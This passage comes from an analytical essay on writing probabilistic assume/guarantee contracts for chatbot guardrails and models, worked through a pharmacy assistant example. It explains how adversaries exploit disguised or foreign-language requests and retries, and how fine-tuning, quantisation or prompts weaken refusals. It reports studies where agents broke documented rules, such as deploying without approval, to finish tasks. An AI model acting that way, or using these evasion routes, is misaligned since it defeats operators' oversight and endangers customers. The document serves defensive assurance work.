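The conditions of use are also harder to describe. Engineers agree on how to measure distance from a taxiway's centre line. They can grade fog, and they know that it affects cameras. The chain could imitate Watson and colleagues by testing English and Polish questions separately, which would reveal a difference that can't be seen in a pooled score. It could also separate long questions from short ones, or questions about different groups of drugs. But there is no agreed set of dimensions for a conversation, and no agreed measure of how far one question is from another. "Can I take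 this with alcohol?" and "Can I take this with paracetamol?" differ by one word, but testing only one might reveal very little about the other.

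## Assumptions about inputs and users

The guardrail's maker can collect requests that its product should block and count how many get through, even though there may be no agreed way to measure how far apart two conversations are. The count supports a numerical promise, such as "it blocks 98% of harmful requests". Whether that promise is true at the pharmacy chain depends on what the chain's customers ask, so the contract needs an assumption about them.

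### Contracts with probabilities

In a *probabilistic contract*, the provider promises that the guarantee holds with probability at least p, given that the assumption holds. *Probabilistic Contracts* (Delahaye, Caillaud and Legay, 2011) develops a theory of such contracts for both reliability and availability. Reliability is usually the probability that a system completes a whole run without failing, and availability is the share of the time that it works. If a guardrail misses one harmful request out of fifty in a conversation, its availability is 98%, but the whole conversation counts as a failure for reliability. Anyone linking contracts in a chain therefore needs to know whether p applies to requests or conversations.

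*A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* divides the inputs that a component does not control into two kinds. Random inputs follow a probability distribution specified in the contract. Non-deterministic inputs may take any value, and the contract assigns them no probabilities. A component meets its contract at level β if, with probability at least β over the random inputs, it satisfies its saturated guarantee whatever the non-deterministic inputs are.

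Suppose the language of a harmful request is random, with 90% in English and 10% in Polish, and the wording is non-deterministic. If the guardrail blocks every English wording but misses some Polish ones, its level is 90%. If it also misses a single English wording, its level drops to zero. To claim a higher level, the maker must treat the wording as random too, which requires a distribution over everything customers might type.

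These contracts can also hold vacuously, because a saturated guarantee counts every behaviour that breaks the assumption as a success. If a contract assumes English and only 5% of requests are in English, a guardrail that never blocks anything meets the contract at a level of 95%. An integrator should therefore ask how often the guarantee holds among cases that satisfy the assumption, which is what p means here.

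One probabilistic contract can refine another only if both assign the same distribution to the random inputs they share. A buyer therefore cannot use a contract written for one mix of customers in place of one written for another, even when the guardrail is identical. If two components meet their contracts at levels β₁ and β₂, the pair meets the combined contract at level β₁β₂, but only if each has its own random inputs and the two sets are independent. The pharmacy's guardrail and its model read the same question, so this rule does not apply, and the pair would need one of the other bounds for chains of components.

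### The operational profile

A component's *operational profile* is the distribution of inputs it receives in use. A guardrail's miss rate, p, is meaningful only for a given profile. If a guardrail always catches one phrasing of a request and never catches another, its maker can truthfully report any miss rate from 0 to 100% by choosing how often each phrasing appears in the test.

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance*, built a method around the profile. It estimates the probability λ that a classifier gets its next input wrong. They divide the possible inputs into small cells and estimate two numbers for each cell i: the probability Opᵢ that the next input falls in it, and the error rate λᵢ inside it. Then

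λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ

In the simplest example, the inputs are points in a square divided into 62,500 cells. The plain average of the cells' error rates was 0.30%, but the average weighted by the profile was 0.49%. The weighted average was higher because the classifier made most of its mistakes near the boundary between two classes, where inputs were also most common.

The method assumes that each cell is small enough for all inputs in it to have the same correct label. Dong and colleagues base this on the finding that, in the image datasets researchers have examined, pictures of different things are always at least a certain distance apart. The pharmacy cannot rely on such a distance, because replacing "my son" with "my cat" in a question about paracetamol, which is poisonous to cats, changes the correct answer.

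Many cells contain no labelled examples. For these, Dong and colleagues take a majority vote of the classifier's own predictions as the correct label, assuming that the classifier does better than chance in every cell. They acknowledge that this is a strong assumption if the classifier performs very badly in some regions. Those regions are the most important ones to find for a safety argument, and Dong and colleagues suggest paying people to label the data there.

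The profile is also hard to obtain. Developers usually balance training data so that a classifier does well on every kind of input, which means the data doesn't reflect how often each kind occurs in use. Dong and colleagues suggest starting with historical data from similar products, having experts adjust the weights, and updating the profile from live data. They consider this manageable because nobody has to label the inputs. Before launch, the pharmacy chain could use searches on its website and notes from its telephone line. But people may ask a machine things they would not ask a pharmacist, so the first profile is likely to need correcting.

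### Three ways to write the assumption

Suppose the guardrail's maker has tested it on harmful requests of three kinds. Disguised requests hide their purpose, for example inside a story. All the figures are invented:

| Kind of harmful request | Miss rate | Share in the maker's test | Share at the pharmacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 1% | 90% | 50% |
| Other languages | 8% | 8% | 45% |
| Disguised | 20% | 2% | 5% |

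The maker's overall miss rate is 0.90 × 1% + 0.08 × 8% + 0.02 × 20% = 1.94%. With the pharmacy's shares, the rate is 0.50 × 1% + 0.45 × 8% + 0.05 × 20% = 5.1%. If customers make 1,000 harmful requests a week, about 51 get through, while the chain would expect 19 based on the maker's figure.

The maker could publish the 1.94% on the assumption that "the inputs resemble our test set". The chain cannot check this, because the maker has not specified which features have to match or how closely. Both sets of requests are about medicines, so the chain could claim that they are alike and the maker could dispute this after an accident, both in good faith.

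The maker could instead state a limit on how much the miss rate can rise when the mix of requests changes. One measure of the change is the *total variation distance*, the share of requests that would have to switch groups to turn one mix into the other. Turning the maker's mix into the pharmacy's moves 40 of every 100 requests out of the plain English group, 37 to other languages and 3 to disguised requests, so the distance is 0.40. In the worst case, the guardrail caught all 40 before the switch and misses all 40 after it, so the miss rate at the pharmacy is at most 1.94% + 40%, or about 41.9%.

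Another measure is the largest *weight ratio*, the greatest factor by which any group is more common at the pharmacy than in the test. Write pᵢ for a group's share in the test, qᵢ for its share at the pharmacy, and mᵢ for its miss rate. The ratios qᵢ/pᵢ are 0.56 for plain English, 5.625 for other languages and 2.5 for disguised requests. No group can contribute more than 5.625 times as many misses as it did in the test, so the total cannot grow by more than that factor either:

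sum of qᵢmᵢ = sum of (qᵢ/pᵢ) × pᵢmᵢ ≤ 5.625 × 1.94% = 10.9%

The weight ratio gives the better limit here because the original miss rate is low. But it gives no limit if the pharmacy has a group of requests that the maker never tested, because that group's share of the test is zero. The total variation distance still gives a limit in that case. With either measure, the maker can keep its results for each group secret.

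If the maker publishes a table of miss rates for each group, the chain can weight the rates by its own shares and get the overall miss rate of 5.1% directly. It can also see where the misses come from. Other languages account for 3.6 of the 5.1 percentage points, so the chain would gain more from a better guardrail for those languages than from work on disguises.

With a limit on the difference, unlike an all-or-nothing assumption, a small violation does only a little damage. In *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026) want contracts for AI agents whose guarantees weaken at most in proportion to the violation. The total variation limit is a simple case, since each percentage point of requests that switches groups adds at most one percentage point to the miss rate. Such contracts need a measure of distance, and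 Bensalem and colleagues acknowledge that there isn't yet one for the meaning of text. Comparing the groups' shares of requests provides a distance only because it ignores all differences within a group.

### When rates within a group do not carry over

The 5.1% is correct only if the guardrail misses the same proportion of each group at the pharmacy as in the test. Suppose four-fifths of the maker's requests in other languages were in Spanish, where the guardrail misses 2%, and one-fifth were in Polish, where it misses 32%. The average is 8%, as in the table. If all the pharmacy's requests in other languages are in Polish, the guardrail's actual miss rate there is 0.50 × 1% + 0.45 × 32% + 0.05 × 20% = 15.9%.

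That is about three times the calculated rate and also exceeds the 10.9% limit. When the chain calculates the limits from shares of groups, they depend on the same condition as the table, although they seemed to require less information. Making Polish a separate group makes the weight-ratio limit valid again but loosens it to 54.6%, because Polish requests go from 1.6% of the maker's test to 45% at the pharmacy, a ratio of about 28.

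If the chain kept splitting groups until each contained a single question, the condition would hold automatically for a guardrail that judges each question by its text alone. But hardly any question would appear in both sets, so the total variation distance would be close to 1, the weight ratio would have no upper limit, and neither measure would be useful. No formula determines the right groups, so whoever writes the contract has to choose groups that are large enough to count and whose questions are similar enough for the rates to carry over.

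A test can at least expose a bad choice. If the chain runs 200 harmful requests in Polish and the true miss rate is 8%, it should see about 16 misses, and it would see more than 24 only about 2% of the time. At a miss rate of 32%, it would see about 64. This test takes far fewer requests than testing the finished assistant, which would need 30,000 answers. But before launch somebody has to invent the requests, and an employee may be no better than the maker at guessing what a Polish customer might type.

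The shares are hard to estimate because the chain may know which languages its customers use without knowing the languages and disguises of the *harmful* requests. It could use its log of blocked requests, but the log omits every harmful request the guardrail missed, including all those with a disguise that always works. At the rates in the table, disguised requests would make up 4.2% of the pharmacy's blocked requests, although they make up 5% of its harmful requests.

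Some requests will not fit any tested group. In *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety*, Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues (2022) count every use outside the tested scope as a certain failure, because nobody can test a representative sample of everything else. Their example is a detector that must miss fewer than 0.2% of the stop signs on German public roads, with 99.99% confidence. If the detector is never used outside that scope, it must make fewer than 149 misses in a test on 100,000 images. If 0.05% of its uses are outside the scope, perhaps because a car crosses into France, those uses account for a quarter of the permitted failures, so the detector must miss no more than about 0.15% within the scope.

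That 0.05% usually has to come partly from expert judgement. In the example it also grows with time, because sign designs and the look of the streets change, so the claim is made for a particular date. The rule works well when inputs rarely fall outside the scope. If the guardrail's contract covered only plain English, half of the pharmacy's harmful requests would be outside it, and the chain would support only the claim that the guardrail misses at most 50.5% of all harmful requests.

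### Guardrails on unfamiliar data

Published comparisons suggest that some guardrails perform very differently on different sets of requests. *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) includes results for OpenAI's Moderation API, a service that flags harmful text, on three collections of labelled examples: 61.41 on ToxicChat, 37.8 on AEGIS 2.0 and 12.1 on WildGuardMix. The 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama Guard 3 scored 77.3 on AEGIS 2.0 and 76.8 on WildGuardMix. The drop between datasets therefore depends on the guardrail, so a buyer can't apply one correction factor to every product.

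Some of the drop may come from disagreement about what counts as harmful, because the people who built these datasets used different definitions. A guardrail can score badly because it follows its own policy. The customer is no safer when the policy allows a dangerous request than when the guardrail fails to recognise it, but the integrator's remedy differs. The chain needs a guardrail with a different policy in the first case and one with better training in the second.

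The subject of the conversation also matters. *Poly-Guard* (2025) compared 19 guardrails in eight domains and found that they specialise. Two Granite Guardian models, for instance, did consistently well in human resources, finance and education, where the language is formal. The models' relative performance was consistent across the subdomains of a domain. This partly supports using domains as groups in a table of rates, but it is weaker evidence than a stable miss rate would be, because two guardrails can keep their order while both get much worse.

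An integrator might try to predict where its guardrail will fail. *CorrectGuard* (2026) tests models that estimate whether a guardrail's verdict is correct. Each of 13 datasets was held out in turn, so the predictor was always tested on one it had not seen. The most consistent methods, which learn from examples in the predictor's prompt, were on average 10.1 to 25.8 percentage points more accurate than trusting every verdict. Two of the three such methods outperformed the guardrail on 11 of the 13 datasets.

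A gain of 25.8 points is possible only if the guardrail was wrong at least 25.8% of the time, so some of the guardrails were unreliable on these datasets. The predictors helped less as the guardrails became more accurate. The predictors could help the pharmacy choose which verdicts a pharmacist should review, but they would not discharge an assumption about the miss rate, because the chain cannot know in advance whether its own customers resemble the 11 datasets or the other two.

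An integrator may also learn little about an assistant's actions from rates measured on its text. Bensalem and colleagues cite a benchmark on which 16 AI agents scored 68.4% for the safety of their text and 30.4% for the safety of their actions. The two scores come from different tasks, and no single cause explains the gap. But if the pharmacy lets its assistant fill a customer's basket, it should ask for separate figures for text and actions.

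These measurements also go out of date. Bensalem and colleagues note that a contract can keep its form when a developer replaces the underlying model, but that someone has to re-estimate its probabilities from new runs. Changing the system prompt also requires new estimates, because it alters the answers that a guardrail has to check. A table of rates therefore needs to state which versions and settings it applies to.

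### Who is asking

So far the assumptions have been about text. But the person behind a question affects what the question looks like and also what the answer can do:

| What differs | Effect on the question | Effect on the harm |
|---|---|---|
| Age | A teenager may use slang that the maker never tested | An adult's dose can poison a small child |
| Language | The guardrail may recognise fewer harmful requests | A customer may misread a warning in her second language |
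| Expertise | A nurse mentions the patient's weight and kidney function; most customers do not | A nurse is more likely to notice a dose that is ten times too high |
| Intent | Somebody who wants to poison a relative hides the purpose | A correct answer may be the harmful one |

The second column can in principle go into the operational profile, because it changes which questions the system receives. Hampus and Nyberg, who work on contracts for physical systems, list human behaviour among the sources of randomness that a contract theory has to handle. The third column is harder to include because a guardrail's miss rate does not measure harm.

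Suppose a wrong dose injures 1 adult in 100 and 1 child in 20. If children take 2% of the wrong doses that get past the guardrail, 1,000 of these doses cause about 11 injuries. If children take 20%, they cause 18. The guardrail can have the same miss rate in both cases. To support a claim about injuries, the chain needs a joint profile of people and questions, and an estimate of harm for each combination.

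A user's intent also affects what counts as a miss. A careful parent and a poisoner might both ask "Which painkillers are dangerous together?", and a guardrail that reads only the text must treat them alike. Whoever labels the test set has to decide whether the guardrail should block the question, partly by guessing who usually asks it. If the maker had office workers in mind and the integrator runs a service for people in crisis, the maker's labels may be wrong for that service even though the questions are the same.

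### Logins, age checks and policies

Bensalem and colleagues use the assumption "authorised request" for the part of an agent's safeguards that deals with users. Their example is a caregiver who sends a robot to check on residents in their rooms. The system can look up whether the caregiver has permission to give that instruction, and her role determines where the robot may go and how fast. This assumption is precise because an institution has already given everyone a role, unlike the members of the public who use a pharmacy's website.

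The login is still useful because it links requests to an account that may have a date of birth and a list of prescriptions. The pharmacy chain can pass these to the model. This replaces the assumption that the customer mentions her age and other medicines with the assumptions that the pharmacy's record is up to date and that she is asking about herself. The chain has procedures for keeping records up to date. To check the second assumption, the assistant can ask "Is this for you?", which will identify a customer who is asking on her mother's behalf if she answers honestly.

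An age check is another component with its own contract. Suppose 5% of visitors are under 16, and the check stops 90% of them and lets everyone else through. About 1 in 190 of the visitors who get through is then under 16. That may be low enough for the chain's argument, but only if the maker of the age check measured the 90% on people like the chain's visitors. The figure also applies only at the moment of the check, so it doesn't cover a child who picks up a parent's unlocked phone an hour later.

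A usage policy establishes less than either. The customer's click shows that the chain displayed a rule such as "Do not use this service for children", not that anyone follows it. The chain can't train its customers as the railway trains its staff, but it can enforce the rule. If it samples conversations and closes the accounts of people who break the rule, its records can support a claim about how often people break it. Without such records, the policy may help decide who is to blame after an accident, but it does not discharge the assumption.

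### What restricted access can establish

Restricted-access programmes go further by choosing the users. In 2026, developers of models with strong hacking abilities use these programmes to give approved organisations abilities withheld from the public, because intent is especially hard to judge in this field. A security team testing its own network needs to know how to exploit a flaw, and its request may look exactly like a criminal's.

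The developer in effect offers two weak contracts for one model. The public contract assumes little about the user and guarantees that the model refuses advanced hacking requests. The restricted contract drops that guarantee and assumes that the user is authorised. Much of the safety argument then depends on the vetting of users.

Vetting can establish that an organisation exists, that a named person works there, and that somebody will answer for misuse. It can also lower the share of users who are malicious. Suppose 1 applicant in 1,000 is malicious, and the vetting rejects 90% of malicious applicants and 10% of honest ones. About 1 approved user in 9,000 is then malicious. But this is a rate per person, and one malicious user can send thousands of requests to a model that no longer refuses them. The developer therefore needs to limit what a single account can do before anybody notices,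 as well as keep the rate of malicious users low.

Vetting doesn't establish that each request is within the user's authority. A tester who is allowed to attack her employer's servers isn't allowed to attack a competitor's, and the model receives only a network address. The developer could require proof that the customer controls the target before the model acts against it. The check would then depend on ownership, which a computer can often verify, rather than on intent. This requirement would not help with requests for general knowledge, which have no target.

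The user may also be a program. The contracts that Bensalem and colleagues propose cover instructions from a single person and give no assurance about messages from other AI agents. Bensalem and colleagues suggest adding a layer that traces each instruction back through the agents to a verified human. An approved organisation that connects the model to its own agents would need something similar, because those agents could read a document containing a stranger's instructions.

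### Adversaries who adapt

An operational profile assumes that users' behaviour does not depend on the guardrail. Dong and colleagues' calculation treats successive inputs as independent, which may be reasonable for an underwater robot's camera. But someone who wants a forbidden answer looks at what the guardrail blocked and tries something else, so the distribution of requests changes in response.

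Such an adversary can use the table of rates to choose what to send. Disguised requests have the highest miss rate, so he sends only those, and the pharmacy's miss rate rises from 5.1% to 20%. Even 20% is too low, because it is an average over many disguises, and once he finds one that works, he can use it every time. In the terms of the 2008 theory, the wording is a non-deterministic input, and the guardrail's level is zero if any wording gets through.

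Cryptographers face the same difficulty and do not try to predict what an attacker will send. They state limits on what the attacker can do, such as the amount of computing power, and claim security within those limits. A guardrail's maker could replace the missing distribution with limits of the same kind:

| Limit on | Possible wording | How the chain could show it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|---|
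| Attempts | Each person has at most three attempts a day at a harmful request | The application counts blocked requests and then locks the assistant | One person opens several accounts |
| Access | The adversary learns only whether a request was blocked and has no copy of the guardrail | The chain hides scores and reasons, and the maker confirms that it keeps the model private | The adversary practises on another company's website that uses the same guardrail |
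| Skill | The adversary uses only disguises in the maker's catalogue of a given date | The chain cannot show it | Somebody invents a new disguise |

If the number of attempts is limited, the formula for the taxiing aircraft's bright and dark stretches also applies to the chain. If each attempt succeeds with probability at most s, whatever happened in the earlier attempts, then the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds is at most 1 − (1 − s)ᵏ. When s is 20%, this bound is 48.8% for three attempts and 89.3% for ten. To keep the probability below 1% over three attempts, the maker would have to reduce s to about 0.33%.

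The words "whatever happened in the earlier attempts" matter most, because an ordinary test measures the average success of separate requests, while an adversary's third attempt benefits from the first two. The maker would have to measure s with testers who see each refusal and respond to it. Repeated questions must also count as attempts in the chain, even if the customer changes nothing. As Bensalem and colleagues point out, an AI agent may produce a different plan each time it receives the same instruction, because its model chooses words partly at random. A "Try again" button therefore gives the adversary another chance to succeed.

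The limits also depend on one another. A limit of three attempts a day is a serious obstacle if the adversary can practise only on the pharmacy's website. If the maker has published the guardrail for download, the adversary can test a million wordings at home and start at the pharmacy with one that he knows will work. The chain can use its own logs to discharge the assumption about attempts, but it would also need the maker's assurance about who can access the guardrail, including through the maker's other customers.

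Skill is the hardest limit to state. The maker could express it as effort, for example "up to 40 hours of work by a professional tester", and hire testers to supply evidence. If 20 testers each work for 40 hours and none succeeds, the maker can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than 14% of such testers would succeed. That is a weak claim for a product with many determined adversaries, and it assumes that each one works alone. If one succeeds and posts the wording on a forum, any customer can paste it into the pharmacy's assistant in seconds.

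## Assumptions about the system prompt and configuration

The pharmacy chain cannot choose what its customers type, but it writes the system prompt and picks the model's version and settings, so assumptions about these should be easier to discharge than assumptions about customer input. How much easier depends on how the model's maker words the assumptions. For example, one of the base model's assumptions was that the system prompt does not tell the model to drop its cautions, which is hard to check as worded.

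### Three strengths of assumption

Suppose the chain's prompt reads:

> You answer questions about medicines for customers of Hillside Pharmacy. Give the dose on the label. Tell anyone with kidney disease to speak to a pharmacist. The nearest branch is on Mill Road and closes at 6 p.m.

The strictest assumption is that the prompt is one exact text, which the maker has tested. The chain can check this with a hash, a short code computed from the text that in practice changes if any character does. The hash has to be computed from what the model actually receives, because other software may add to the prompt. Llama's template can insert a date, for example, and Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, fixed that date to keep test runs comparable. With this precaution the check is almost perfect, but the maker has to test a new text whenever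 the chain changes anything in the prompt, even the closing time of the Mill Road branch.

A looser assumption is that the prompt follows a template with a few slots, here for the branch, the closing time and the language of the answers. A parser, a program that checks text against fixed rules, can confirm that each slot holds a permitted value and that nothing else has changed. The chain can then update a closing time but can't add a sentence about flu vaccinations. The maker has more to test, because 300 branches, 10 closing times and 2 languages give 6,000 permitted prompts. An average test result across all of them is not enough, because one bad combination would hardly change it, yet every customer of that branch would get the bad prompt. A slot for free text, such as "today's notice", would remove the template's protection, since a branch manager could write "Our pharmacist has approved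 all doses today."

The loosest assumption is that nothing in the prompt weakens the model's cautions. The chain may write any draft, but a person or another model has to judge each one because the assumption concerns meaning. Suppose 5% of drafts weaken the cautions, and the judge rejects 80% of those and 10% of the harmless ones. Out of 1,000 drafts, 10 bad ones and 855 harmless ones pass, so about 1.2% of approved prompts violate the assumption. That rate is worse for prompts than for customers' questions, because a bad prompt affects every conversation until somebody replaces it.

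Four possible edits to the pharmacy's prompt show the difference:

| Edit | Exact text | Template | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change "6 p.m." to "5 p.m." | Rejected | Allowed | Allowed |
| Add "Mention our flu vaccinations" | Rejected | Rejected | Allowed |
| Add "Customers hate being sent elsewhere, so settle the question yourself" | Rejected | Rejected | Depends on the judge |
| Add "Leave out warnings about doses" | Rejected | Rejected | Rejected, unless the judge makes a mistake |

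If the guarantee stays the same, a contract that allows more prompts refines one that allows fewer. The chain would therefore prefer the assumption about meaning, but the maker can test only a tiny share of the prompts this assumption allows.

### When only the instructions change

An assumption about what a prompt means is useful only if a judge who reads the prompt can predict its effect on the model. *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety* (Gupta and Tanwisuth, 2026) varied the system prompt while keeping the requests fixed. It used eight kinds of prompt, such as ones that told the model to answer directly, to refuse harmful requests or to ask for clarification. Each kind was written at three levels of clarity and in three versions. Ten open-weight models received 850 safe and unsafe requests, but GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro received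 only 28 to 30 because of the cost.

A model that refuses more unsafe requests may have become better at recognising them, or it may simply refuse more of everything. To separate the two, write H for the share of unsafe requests that the model refuses and F for the share of safe ones. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve. Then

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

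A higher d′ means the model's refusals better separate unsafe requests from safe ones. A lower c means it refuses more of both.

The prompts mostly changed c, which averaged 0.553 under prompts that told the models to answer and 0.302 under prompts that told them to refuse. All 13 models moved in that direction. Differences in d′ were smaller and less consistent. For a model with a d′ of 2.4, about the average, this change in c would raise refusals of unsafe requests from about 74% to 82%, and of safe ones from about 4% to 7%. Clearer prompts also produced more refusals without reliably improving d′. A sterner prompt would therefore probably prevent some dangerous answers at the pharmacy but also turn away more customers with ordinary questions.

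These figures also depend on a judge, because Gupta and Tanwisuth used language models to label the replies. One person checked 105 of the replies and agreed with the models' labels on 68.6% of them. The models were sorting replies into six kinds, so this figure isn't an error rate for judging prompts, but it is a reason not to assume that such a judge is nearly always right.

The judge would have guessed correctly that "refuse" produces more refusals than "answer", but the size of an effect is harder to predict. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) reports that a safety instruction in the prompt made all seven models it tested safer, but with very different side effects. GPT-4o's usability score fell from 79.2% to 4.2%, while GPT-5.4-mini still scored 79.2% with the instruction. The chain would therefore have to retest even a sensible prompt whenever it changed models.

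A judge may also approve an instruction that does harm without mentioning safety. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Leave the Task Unfinished*, gave AI agents tasks that they could finish only by breaking a documented rule, such as deploying software without the release manager's approval. In some runs, they added a line to the task telling the agent to finish it, and sent reminders when the agent tried to stop early. The share of runs with violations rose from 38.9% to 68.8% across three open-weight models, and from zero to 27.1% in a commercial model.

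The tasks were impossible by design, so these rates do not apply to ordinary work. The additions were also not part of the agents' standing system prompt. But a judge looking for weakened cautions would find nothing wrong with "see this through to completion". The pharmacy's similar instruction, "settle the question yourself", could discourage the model from referring a customer with kidney disease to a pharmacist.

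Two texts with the same meaning can also have different effects. *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?* (2025) reports that models accept one wording of a request and refuse a close paraphrase. It tested users' requests, not system prompts. If system prompts work the same way, a judge who understands a prompt's meaning perfectly will still miss some of its effects.

The maker could avoid much of this by replacing the judge with a test. It would supply a set of questions with the model, and the assumption would be that the model still passes with the chain's own prompt. The chain would run the test after every edit. This allows almost as much freedom as the assumption about meaning and measures the effect of each edit directly, though only on the questions in the set.

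### Whether the model keeps to its role

The chain can prove which prompt it sent, but not that the model will obey it. Lei, Gumma and colleagues (2025), in *OffTopicEval*, tested obedience with 21 detailed role prompts, for roles such as a bank's helper or a medical scheduler. Each prompt listed what the assistant may and must not do. The researchers then asked questions that belonged to the role, exam questions that did not, and the same exam questions after a language model had rewritten them to look relevant. These are some of the results in English:

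| Model | Relevant questions accepted | Plain off-topic questions refused | Disguised off-topic questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 94.8% | 99.9% | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 99.8% | 95.1% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5 | 99.1% | 98.4% | 63.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 99.9% | 7.9% | 78.0% |
| Llama-3.3 (70B) | 99.6% | 69.7% | 4.2% |

The off-topic questions were harmless, so the test measures whether models follow the prompt, not whether they are dangerous, and newer models may do better. Still, "the prompt restricts the assistant to medicines" and "the assistant answers only questions about medicines" are different statements. The chain can discharge the first with a hash, but the second is a guarantee that the model's maker has to support with evidence.

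Lei and colleagues also added a sentence after each question telling the model to focus on its system prompt. Llama-3.3 then refused 85.4% of the disguised questions and still accepted 98.3% of the relevant ones. With the same sentence, Gemma-3 (27B) accepted only 37.1% of relevant questions, down from 73.7%.

A model can also become less likely to follow its system prompt during a conversation. As a human-resources helper, Llama-3.3 normally refused 68.9% of disguised questions, but after it had answered one, it refused only 2.8% of the rest. A maker that tests only the first question in a conversation would miss this drop, so its guarantee should state how long a conversation it covers.

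### The rest of the configuration

Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026 as one model with different safeguards. A refusal rate for "the model" is therefore incomplete without a list of the safeguards that were on. If a provider's classifiers block some requests before they reach the model, the published rate measures the model and classifiers together. An integrator that gets the model without those classifiers can't use the rate, because it was measured on a different system.

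Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, changes the model itself. The pharmacy chain might fine-tune on its own leaflets to make the assistant sound more like its pharmacists. Qi and colleagues showed in 2024 that even harmless examples can weaken a model's safety training. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *When Safety Routing Breaks* that 100 harmless examples could be enough. Models that had complied with almost no harmful requests complied with up to 85.7% of them afterwards, though the typical result was lower. A few safety examples could restore the refusals.

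Medical fine-tuning can make a model more or less safe. *JMedEthicBench* (2026), a Japanese multi-turn test of medical safety, compares two medical models with the general models they were built on. The safety score fell from 5.60 to 4.50 for the smaller model and from 6.40 to 4.85 for the larger. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports that safety consistently improved in the UltraMedical models but declined in Meditron3, OpenBioLLM and Aloe.

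The base model's maker cannot know what a customer's fine-tuning will do, so its contract should assume no fine-tuning. *SafeTune* (2026) argues that whoever did the fine-tuning is usually in the best position to measure the damage. In contract terms, that organisation becomes the provider of a new component. If the chain buys a model that somebody else has fine-tuned, it may have little information for measuring the damage itself, because buyers often have only an incomplete account of how the supplier trained the model (*Safety Direction Adapter*, 2026).

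Quantisation stores each of a model's weights with fewer bits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. Developers often check that the smaller copy still writes well and assume that it is still safe. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested this assumption on 51 combinations of model and format. Eleven of them used AWQ or GPTQ, two common methods of reducing weights to 4 bits. In seven of these eleven, the quality score stayed within two points of the original or improved, while the refusal rate for harmful requests fell by about 12 to 68 percentage points. The largest models tested had about 7 billion parameters, so the drop may be smaller in larger ones.

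The number of bits does not predict the damage either. Kaya compared three small models with their 4-bit copies. When Kaya supplied the first words of a compliant reply, the copy of Qwen2.5-3B went on to produce harmful content in 24.2% of cases, against 18.0% for the original. On a different test, which used requests designed to get around a model's refusals, the copy of Llama-3.2-3B complied less often than the original (34.8% against 45.0%), but it also refused more harmless requests written in the same style. The third model showed no significant change.

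Kaya then replaced the rounding errors with random errors of the same size, and the average effect was close to zero. The effect therefore depended on the particular rounding errors. A contract that assumes "4-bit weights" is too vague, so the maker should name the exact file.

Settings that don't change a model's weights can also affect its behavior. *Temperature* controls how randomly a model chooses its words. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests to four models, five times at each of four temperatures. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of the requests did not get the same verdict (refusal, partial answer or full answer) every time. Even at temperature zero, where a model should always choose the most likely word, 5% to 12% of verdicts varied, partly because the judge assigning them was inconsistent. Higher temperatures did not simply make the models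 comply more, so a guarantee about the average compliance rate may hold better across temperatures than a guarantee about a particular request.

Many models can also reason at length before they answer, and integrators may switch this off to save money. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, fine-tuned a reasoning model on medical advice, some of it subtly harmful. With reasoning on, its answers looked no worse than those of a model trained only on correct advice, even when three-quarters of the training advice was harmful, but with reasoning off, they got steadily worse as the harmful share grew. If the supplier had tested the model only with reasoning on, the pharmacy chain could expose a hidden fault by switching reasoning off.

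Tools are also part of the configuration. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that two models refused requests when they could only write text, but took forbidden actions when given the same prompts and access to tools.

### When the model changes

A new version of the model may replace the old one without a new system argument only if its contract refines the old contract, meaning it assumes no more and guarantees no less. A lower average error rate doesn't establish this. Suppose the old version gives a wrong dose in 0.5% of answers in English and 2% in Polish, and the new one in 0.2% and 3%. On a test set that is 90% English, the overall rate falls from 0.65% to 0.48%. But if 45% of the pharmacy's questions are in Polish, the pharmacy's overall rate rises from about 1.2% to 1.5%. The new contract also fails to refine the old one if the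 maker tested the new version only with reasoning on and the old contract had no such condition.

A new version can refine the old one without giving the same answers. Kaya found that even 8-bit copies, whose overall rates did not change significantly, got a different verdict on 3% to 10% of requests. Hardly any update would satisfy a contract that guaranteed a particular verdict on every request, but a contract that guarantees a rate for each group of requests allows individual verdicts to change.

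But somebody then has to show that no rate has got worse, and a test that finds no difference may be too small to detect one. Kaplan first compares two samples of answers from the same model to see how much they differ by chance, and reports how large a change the test could still miss. With a modest number of questions, the method reliably detects changes of a few percentage points. The pharmacy wants fewer than one dangerous answer in 10,000, or 0.01%. A hundredfold increase would raise that rate to only 1%, and such a test could easily miss the change.

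Release notes can show that a new version does not refine the old one, for example by listing a setting the chain relies on as no longer supported, but they can rarely establish that it does. "Refuses fewer harmless questions" may mean that the model recognises harmless questions better, or that it refuses less of everything. To support a replacement, the notes would have to list the assumptions and the rates for each group, for both versions and in a named configuration.

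With *version pinning*, the integrator requests one fixed version instead of a general name that the provider can redirect to newer ones. The general name is risky. Kaplan describes a 2026 study by Kirgis and colleagues that tested ChatGPT-5 twice under the same name, two months apart, and found that the balance between harmful and helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. Pinning solves this only if the provider also keeps everything else behind the name fixed. How much the chain can check for itself depends on who runs the model:

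| Part of the configuration | The chain runs the model | The provider runs the model |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | Hash of the full text that the model receives | Hash of the text that the chain sends; the provider must confirm that it adds nothing |
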